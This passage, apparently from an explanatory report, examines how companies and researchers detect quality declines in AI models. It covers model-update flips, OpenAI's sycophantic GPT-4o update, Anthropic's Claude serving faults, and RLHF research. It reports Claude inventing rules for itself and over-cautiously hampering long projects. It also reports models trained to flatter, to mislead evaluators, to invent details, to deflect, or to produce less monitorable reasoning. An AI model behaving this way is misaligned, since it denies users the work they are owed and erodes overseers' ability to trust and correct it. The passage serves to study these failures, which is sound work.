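Ensembles did best, but they require about 16 times as much computation, and Yan and colleagues consider them impractical for large services. Distillation prevented 20 new mistakes but left about 27 more old ones in place, so it was worthwhile only if a new mistake is at least a third worse than an old one. In another update, which changed both the design and the training data, distillation prevented 11 new mistakes but raised the total by 41, so a new mistake would have to be almost five times as bad as an old one to justify it. Imitating the old model adds more mistakes overall when the new one has improved a lot.

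Echterhoff and colleagues developed a *compatibility adapter*, a small set of extra weights for the new language model. The adapted model is trained to imitate the old version on words it predicts incorrectly and the new version on all others. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut negative flips on HellaSwag by 41% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps because it combined what both versions had learned. It helped much less when the old model was weak. For Phi 1.5 on GSM8K, accuracy fell by three points and negative flips hardly changed.

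Developers can also average the weights of the old and new models. Schumann and colleagues (2024) used this method to reduce flips while preserving gains, according to *RAGFlip* (2026), which measures flips when developers replace the search component of an AI system. Harmon and colleagues found averaging unreliable for language models after post-training. For two of the three models they tried, mixing in even a little of the old version made performance worse.

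Another option is to keep both versions and send risky questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this on three updates, sending at most 10% of questions to the old model. Accuracy clearly improved in only one, which was measured on a programming test with just 17 flips. Flips are hard to predict. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence predicted them well among questions the old model had got right. But nobody knows in advance which questions those are, and across all questions, low confidence predicted flips only slightly better than chance.

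*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a way to make a model that answers questions about images decline those with no valid answer. One existing method lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but this was the net result of losing 62 correct answers and fixing 41 wrong ones. Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that can only replace an answer with "none of the above". The developer sets the filter's threshold on separate questions so that it rejects no more than a chosen share of correct answers.

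With a stricter limit on lost right answers, the filter makes the model decline fewer unanswerable questions. Before the change, the model correctly declined 54.6% of them. With no losses allowed, this rose to 61.9%, and the model kept all its right answers in the final test. With a limit of 0.5%, it rose to 74.1%, but the model lost eight right answers. With the filter's default threshold, it reached 92.2%, but the model lost 298. A developer can set such a limit only with questions whose right answers are already known, so the limit guarantees nothing about other kinds of question that users may ask.

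## How declines in deployed language models were found

A developer can count negative flips only on existing test questions. When an update harms something those questions don't cover, users have to find the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such episodes, so outsiders can compare the companies' test results with users' experiences and count the days between them.

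### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

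OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not reveal an effect of the combination.

The combined model also generally did well in automated tests of maths, coding and conversation, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

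The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against favourable figures and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), an outside analysis by an AI researcher, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. Lambert thinks researchers and engineers are strongly inclined to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. But the right decision is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. Their unease would have been weak evidence against this update if they had felt it about all five major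 updates since GPT-4o's launch, but OpenAI should have taken it much more seriously if they had felt it only about this one.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to notice the problem. Conditions for noticing it were unusually good, because 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and a user could see the fault in a single conversation.

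Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have measured the average correctly. The harm would have been limited to a minority of conversations, and ratings wouldn't reveal it because users who enjoy being flattered give flattering responses a thumbs-up.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give some updates to volunteers for feedback first, and would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

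### Three faults in the system that runs Claude

In August and September 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse because of three faults in the software and servers that run them, not because of a new model. The company explains the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

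A fault in a small share of requests can reach many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. During this period, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. But the requests weren't independent. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, which also offers Claude, the share of affected requests never rose above 0.18%, so most customers there had little reason to believe the complaints.

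The second fault began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was much harder to find. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random from the likely ones. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could produce different most probable tokens, and sometimes the most probable token was left out of the draw. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they removed it and released what they believed was a proper fix.

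The workaround had also hidden a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. It says its evaluations missed the problem because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a test scores only the final result, a task counts as solved even if the model made a mistake along the way, but a person watching it work sees the mistake.

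Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routine change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

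Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. A company can't simply drop these limits to find faults faster, because they protect people who share medical or business secrets with a chatbot. Anthropic promised tools to help it investigate feedback without weakening privacy.

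Anthropic's first public admission covered only part of the problem. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had performed worse than usual for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. Those dates match the second fault on that model, which lasted until 2 September on Sonnet 4. If the notice describes that fault, Anthropic had fixed it on Opus 4.1 while Sonnet 4 still had it.

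Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached every platform by 18 September. On 2 September, it undid the change behind the second fault. For the third, it undid the change on the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' reports about Opus 3 fitted the same fault. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it find and isolate the faults.

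The company promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters. It replaced the shortcut for choosing tokens with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Less than six months later, users complained again that Claude had got worse. This time the causes were in Claude Code, which supplies the model with instructions, settings and the history of the session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes.

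On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *effort*, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. They may not have been satisfied with it, since people often keep a default because they don't know about it or don't connect it with their problem. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, after more customers complained.

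On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, so that resuming would be quicker and cheaper. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

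Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Afterwards it had two of its models review the faulty code. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

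The third change was an addition to the system prompt on 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran had shown a decline.

By then Anthropic was already investigating the older complaints. It removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called *ablation*. It also used a broader set of evaluations, and in one of these the new instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An earlier calculation showed that a drop of about that size can take thousands of test tasks to detect reliably. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

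Anthropic promised remedies that closely match these failures. More of its employees will use the exact version that customers get. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model, along with ablations, for every change to the system prompt. Any change that might reduce intelligence will have a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic also said it would explain its product decisions in more detail through a dedicated account on X.

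The remedies Anthropic promised in 2025 may have worked where it applied them. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that the systems it had promised to monitor were working properly. But users experienced the whole product, and the new declines in quality came from parts the remedies did not cover.

### An audit by a user

An outside audit put figures on the complaints before Anthropic published its explanation. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the GitHub account that filed the audit to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD. The full text also appears under the user name benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude, the tool whose quality was in doubt, produced it from that user's own data.

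The audit covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026, with 234,760 *tool calls*, which are actions such as reading or changing a file. A careful programmer reads the relevant code before changing it, so the audit counts how often Claude did so:

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
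| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic has not verified every claim. The timing fits much less well than the symptoms do. Files read per edit fell by 4.6 in total, and 3.8 of that drop had occurred by the middle period, which was nearly over when Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. The weekly figure had already halved, from 6.3 at the start of February to 3.2 at the end.

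Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, gave as a possible reason a change made on 9 February, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and began letting the model decide how long to reason. Cherny agreed that this would have affected the amount of reasoning, but said the new method tends to work better. Anthropic did not include the change among the three causes, so its account supports the complaints about March and April but does not explain the steepest part of the measured fall.

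The audit has weaknesses. Its good period covers only two weeks, because the January logs were lost, and the number of files read per edit varied from 21.8 to 5.2 in that time. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 14,400 in the next, so the user's work may have changed along with the model. A program for catching premature stopping and similar behaviour was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to such incidents, so it may not have existed earlier.

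The audit's main claim is that quality fell as Anthropic began to hide Claude's reasoning from users in March. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changes only the display. The audit's own estimates support his reply, because the large drop in reasoning length came before the reasoning was hidden. The estimated typical length of a piece of reasoning was about 2,200 characters in early February, 560 at the start of March and 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it.

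The audit provides little evidence about the later changes. User interruptions roughly doubled again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, in a final period that began two days before the deletion bug. This is consistent with the bug having made things worse. The data end two weeks before the word limit.

Other outside figures are less informative. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) includes a report from the head of a security company that his team measured a 47% drop in code quality, but it doesn't explain the measurement. It also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, which is hardly evidence of a sharp decline.

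### How long each decline lasted

The table counts the days from the start of each decline until the company began to undo it.

| Change | Purpose | What tests showed | Who noticed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | More intuitive personality | Good scores, some uneasy testers | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | 4 |
| Requests sent to wrong servers | None, a side effect of preparing for longer inputs | No loss | Users | 30 |
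| Stray characters | Faster running | No loss | Users reported poor answers, Anthropic found the cause | 8 |
| New method of choosing tokens | More accurate choices | No loss | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | 9 and 17 |
| Lower default effort | Shorter waits | Slightly lower intelligence | Users | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Quicker, cheaper return to old sessions | No loss | Users | 15 |
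| Limit on words | Shorter answers | No loss at first, then 3% | Anthropic, during its investigation | 4 |

Not all of these intervals measure how long a decline took to detect. Users told Anthropic soon after 4 March that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so much of the 34 days passed between the first complaints and the decision to act. The word limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic found its effect while investigating other problems. Without the users' complaints, the limit might have stayed much longer.

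Failures that a company measures directly can end much sooner. According to OpenAI (2026), a faulty configuration update on 25 July 2026 made ChatGPT and other OpenAI services return errors in two disruptions lasting about 51 and 34 minutes. Error messages are easy to count, but a reply that is slightly worse than last month's doesn't produce one.

All seven declines also began with a change on a known date rather than through drift, so the investigators had a single change to undo.

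The table can include only declines that somebody found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose two declines begin every month, one that takes a month to find and one that takes two years. After a year, a list of known cases would contain about a dozen declines, all found within a month, and would be missing the dozen slow ones. A reader could easily conclude that companies always find a decline within a month.

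### Trade-offs and faults

Anthropic lowered the default effort after measuring a small loss of intelligence and deciding that shorter waits were worth it. The measurement may well have been right, but the company misjudged how much its customers would mind the loss, and better tests of the model's abilities would not have corrected that misjudgment.

The routing error and the repeated deletion were faults that nobody chose, and they can be found by comparing what the live system does with what its designers intended. The GPT-4o update and the word limit fall in between, because both companies deliberately changed the model's behaviour but did not know about the harm that came with it. These two are closest to the problem of unmeasured qualities. OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked and Anthropic asked for fewer words, and both got those results.

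Much of this account comes only from the companies themselves. After the 2026 episode, some users suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save computing power. Nolan reports that its executives at first implied that nothing was wrong, and later said they had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that by 14 April the company was pointing out that it had listed the change in effort in its public record of updates. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev remarked on the delay.

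Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. Whether the lower default contradicts this depends on whether the setting counts as part of the model. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the aim was to save computation or to shorten waits, because less reasoning does both. Deleting old reasoning plausibly benefited customers too. According to InfoQ, Cherny explained that a customer who returned to a very long session after a break could use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

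There is some reason to believe the companies' accounts. Both admit embarrassing mistakes, and the small differences in dates between Anthropic's statements look more like ordinary record-keeping than concealment. Lambert mentions respected people in the field who thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose. He disagrees, partly because staff who shape models' behaviour at several companies told him they have more immediate problems than keeping users engaged. But he too relies on insiders. No outside investigator has checked either company's records to confirm the causes, the way the Healthcare Commission read patients' notes at Mid Staffordshire.

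### Later episodes

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately reduced the quality of some answers without telling the affected users. Safeguards made its new model, Fable 5, less helpful when it received certain requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic wanted to prevent competitors from using the model to build rival systems, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). The blogger goncalovelosa reports the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

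By the inverse-square rule, an overseer who watched average quality would need about 11 million times as long to detect a loss on that scale as to detect a loss of the same size that affected every request. People instead learned of the restriction by reading the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible within about two days of the launch (Willison, 2026).

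In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging long projects, especially research on AI. Edwin Arbus, who handles communications with Anthropic's users, denied that the company had trained it to do so. He attributed part of the problem to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude sometimes makes rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own work, and was preparing a fix for future versions. In the meantime, the company advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needed.

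Some users cited Claude's own explanations of what it had done as evidence for their accusations. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes the entrepreneur Drew Breunig, who warns that such explanations prove nothing, because the model nearly always apologizes after a failed session, even when its decision was right. Arbus also said that Anthropic had deliberately limited some research abilities in a later version, Fable 5.2. A user whose research project fails therefore can't tell from the result alone whether the cause was a deliberate limit, excessive caution or an ordinary mistake. Neither outlet reports when the excessive caution began, so its detection latency is unknown.

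## When optimization weakens the signals that overseers rely on

Most of the declines described so far left accurate evidence. People could see the soiled sheets on the wards in Stafford, and they could count the negative flips by comparing two models' answers. In Phoenix, though, staff falsified the figures that overseers would have checked. Training an AI model on people's approval can also make the evidence unreliable, even if no one falsifies a record.

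### What approval rewards

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

1. People rate or compare a model's answers.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these judgements.
3. Training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

People approve some wrong answers because they don't spot the mistake, so

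approval = share right × approval rate of right answers + share wrong × approval rate of wrong answers.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is 70%. Training can raise it to 76% in two ways:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers that people approve | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 16 of 40 | 70% |
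| Fewer mistakes | 72 | 11 of 28 | 76% |
| More convincing mistakes | 60 | 22 of 40 | 76% |

The approval figure is the same in both cases, so training will favour whichever change is easier for the model to learn. If mistakes become more convincing, the overseer also gets worse at finding them.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes mistakes more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether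 an output came from before or after training.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. The specialized one was trained on judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

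| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, specialized | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the specialized reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

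The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the faulty programs had become harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more believable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less.

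Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually catch a bad model by reading a few of its outputs, but developers can be misled like anyone else. An automated detector based on a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified the faulty code of a model built to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance here.

### A failed replication

The models in this experiment had seven billion parameters and are several generations old, but the way the researchers trained them is a more serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, which in roughly 87% of cases left too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained could therefore rarely answer correctly except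 by luck, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In reruns of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model that could fit the whole story, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

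They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming result may be more reliable. Although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, they say in another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

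Wen and colleagues replied that cutting inputs short is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, because an overseer often can't check the facts. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained, because without the story that model has no honest way to earn more approval. Neither experiment tests the case that matters most for unmeasured qualities, where the model could find the right answer but the judge couldn't check it. The replication does suggest that when the model and the judge can both see the facts, being right is the easier way to win approval.

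### A reward that rises after quality has peaked

To see when training on a reward model stops helping, researchers need to track true quality throughout, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

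One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score then follows

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)  with  *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score |
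|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Stopping at 147 is best, but a real overseer sees only the proxy score, not the last column. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to 60,000. Training the proxy on more data improved gold scores.

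Optimizing an imperfect proxy causes this decline only if the proxy's errors favour the answers that heavy optimization finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that differs from true quality only by a constant still ranks every answer correctly. Gao and colleagues show that quality also improves when the errors are independent, normally distributed noise, though more slowly than the proxy score. If noise and quality vary equally, half of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality.

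These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to four billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the achievable gain is roughly

σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(*pM*))

where σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, *K* is the limit that developers set on *d*², *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A law of this form fitted their results closely. Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), further optimization brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes more data a weak remedy. If *pM* is 1,000, doubling the gain would require raising it to a trillion.

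Developers can also collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model, which resembles the regular visits in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

All of this work treats the gold model as the truth, but no real overseer can treat human ratings that way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's ratings of identical content spanned the whole scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted half of the preference labels used to train a reward model. Using that model to choose answers did no better than choosing at random, but the model's scores kept rising. If Wu corrupted the labels by reversing them,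 the full set contained no information about preferences, so the failure to improve is unsurprising. The rising scores are more worrying for an overseer who has no other measure of quality.

### Failing to detect a fault and rewarding it

An overseer's failure to detect a behaviour does the most damage when the reward favours that behaviour. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared reward models that differed in what they could not verify. Under one, the language model learned to invent specific details, and under another it learned to deflect questions. The reward models also failed to detect flattery, but they did not reward it, and it persisted without growing. The paper conjectures that flattery would grow if a reward model rewarded agreement, which fits OpenAI's account of how thumbs-up clicks helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

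Overseers of AI models also rely on evidence from the models themselves, such as admissions of failure and written reasoning. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes these admissions as unstable under reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company could see this decline because it was measuring how well the reasoning could be monitored.

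### Losses that no single reply reveals

A person who rates one reply at a time can't see qualities that exist only across many replies, such as *calibration*. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at other levels. Even a well-calibrated model will sometimes give a confident wrong answer, so one such answer doesn't prove bad calibration. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The average gap was less than one percentage point before post-training and about seven points after it.

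The variety of a model's output is another such quality. Someone who asks for a poem may like it without knowing that other people got nearly the same one. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety compared with training on examples of good answers, but improved performance on unfamiliar inputs.

A small preference can be enough to cause this loss. Developers usually limit how far RLHF moves a model from its original behaviour. The optimum under such a limit is

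new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / *λ*)

where a larger *λ* means a stricter limit. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two poems, and the reward for one is higher by 1. With *λ* = 1, the model will write the preferred poem 73% of the time. With *λ* = 0.2, it will do so more than 99% of the time, even though many people may like the other one better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes this collapse to a weak limit.

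Researchers found both losses by comparing many outputs, and measuring calibration also required questions with known answers. The experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how large either loss is in current models.

### Christiano's argument

Could the ability to notice losses erode across a whole society? Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher posting as paulfchristiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how this might happen:

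1. People can pursue a goal by trial and error if they can measure success quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob to work out whether he should vote for Alice requires understanding.
2. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try vastly more strategies.
3. Measured goals, pursued hard enough, come apart from what people wanted. Police who must reduce complaints and make people feel secure can eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures.
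4. At first people recognize such problems and correct them. As the systems grow more complex, correcting them becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave it to machines that optimize some other measurable goal.
5. There may then be no point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. They really will be getting richer for a while, and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals.

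Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper", but he doesn't think it's the most likely future. He says in the comments that in his median outcome, people get AI systems to pursue what they intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thinks the period he describes could be brief.

The experiments show that measured goals and real ones can diverge, although the results with constant errors and simple noise show that they don't always. There is less evidence that machine learning makes this divergence worse than ordinary institutions do. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, rightly includes this comparison in its summary of the argument. Hospitals and factories also sacrificed unmeasured qualities, and none of the experiments compares them with AI systems.

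The claim that correction will become too hard for people is the least tested. Wen and colleagues' evaluators got worse at judging outputs, but they had only minutes, and the replication casts doubt on the cause. We know about every loss in this section because researchers found a way to measure it. That is evidence that people can still notice such losses, but we can infer little from it about losses that nobody has found.

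### Competition and complaints

Customers can punish a firm by leaving when its AI deceives them, but only if they find out. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of eight billion parameters to win over shoppers, voters and social media users simulated by another language model, and told them to stay truthful. After training, Qwen3 misrepresented the product in 1.3% to 1.4% of its sales pitches, depending on the training method, up from 0.9%. The share of its social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to between 4.0% and 4.8%. The other model, Llama 3.1, also misrepresented products more often, but disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%.

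Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the audiences in this study only read messages, so they never received a disappointing product, returned it or warned other shoppers. Competition should work better where buyers discover the truth soon after buying, and much worse where they never do.

Complaints could also lead to corrections. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson argues that systems that learn by trial and error will cause several public outcries before learning to avoid them. A system trained to reduce traffic jams might make people drive in circles so that they don't count as stuck. One trained to reduce reported crime might make the report forms longer. People would quickly notice both. Hobson thinks that few harms would escape notice, and that repeated failures would make people slower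 to trust such systems.

Correcting a system in response to complaints removes only the harms that people complain about. Suppose a traffic system could improve its figures in 20 ways that harm drivers, and people would notice 18 of them. Once people have complained about those 18 and the operators have corrected them, complaints stop and the record shows that every reported problem was solved, but the two unnoticed ways remain. This is much better than leaving all 20, and it may be good enough if the remaining two do little harm. It becomes dangerous if those two are the most harmful, or if a more capable system can find many more that people wouldn't notice.

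### Independent measurement and help from AI

A measurement separate from the reward can catch some of what approval misses. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested random audits during training, with a fine for bad answers. It varied how often answers were audited while holding the expected fine constant. For example, a model that always answers badly receives the same average fine whether half of its answers are audited with a fine of 2 or one in 100 with a fine of 100. Frequent mild audits improved quality, as rated by a judge, but rare severe ones barely did. Two popular fixes, penalizing long answers and combining reward models from different families, gave worse results than no audit.

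If an audit's results affect training, the model will also be optimized to pass the audit. The audit must therefore be able to verify what the reward model can't, and someone has to choose what it checks. Independent measurement can delay the loss of control in Christiano's argument for as long as people know which qualities to check and can still judge them.

AI systems might help with both, for example by searching for changes that nobody has listed. Carl Shulman argues in the comments that Christiano's long, gradual decline is unstable. He says people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximizing systems, but if they have already lost the power to do that, things will quickly get much worse. Christiano agrees that AI can help people avoid the most obvious failures. He thinks most ways for a system to corrupt its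 overseers' evidence would pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognize, though he expects this protection to fail eventually.

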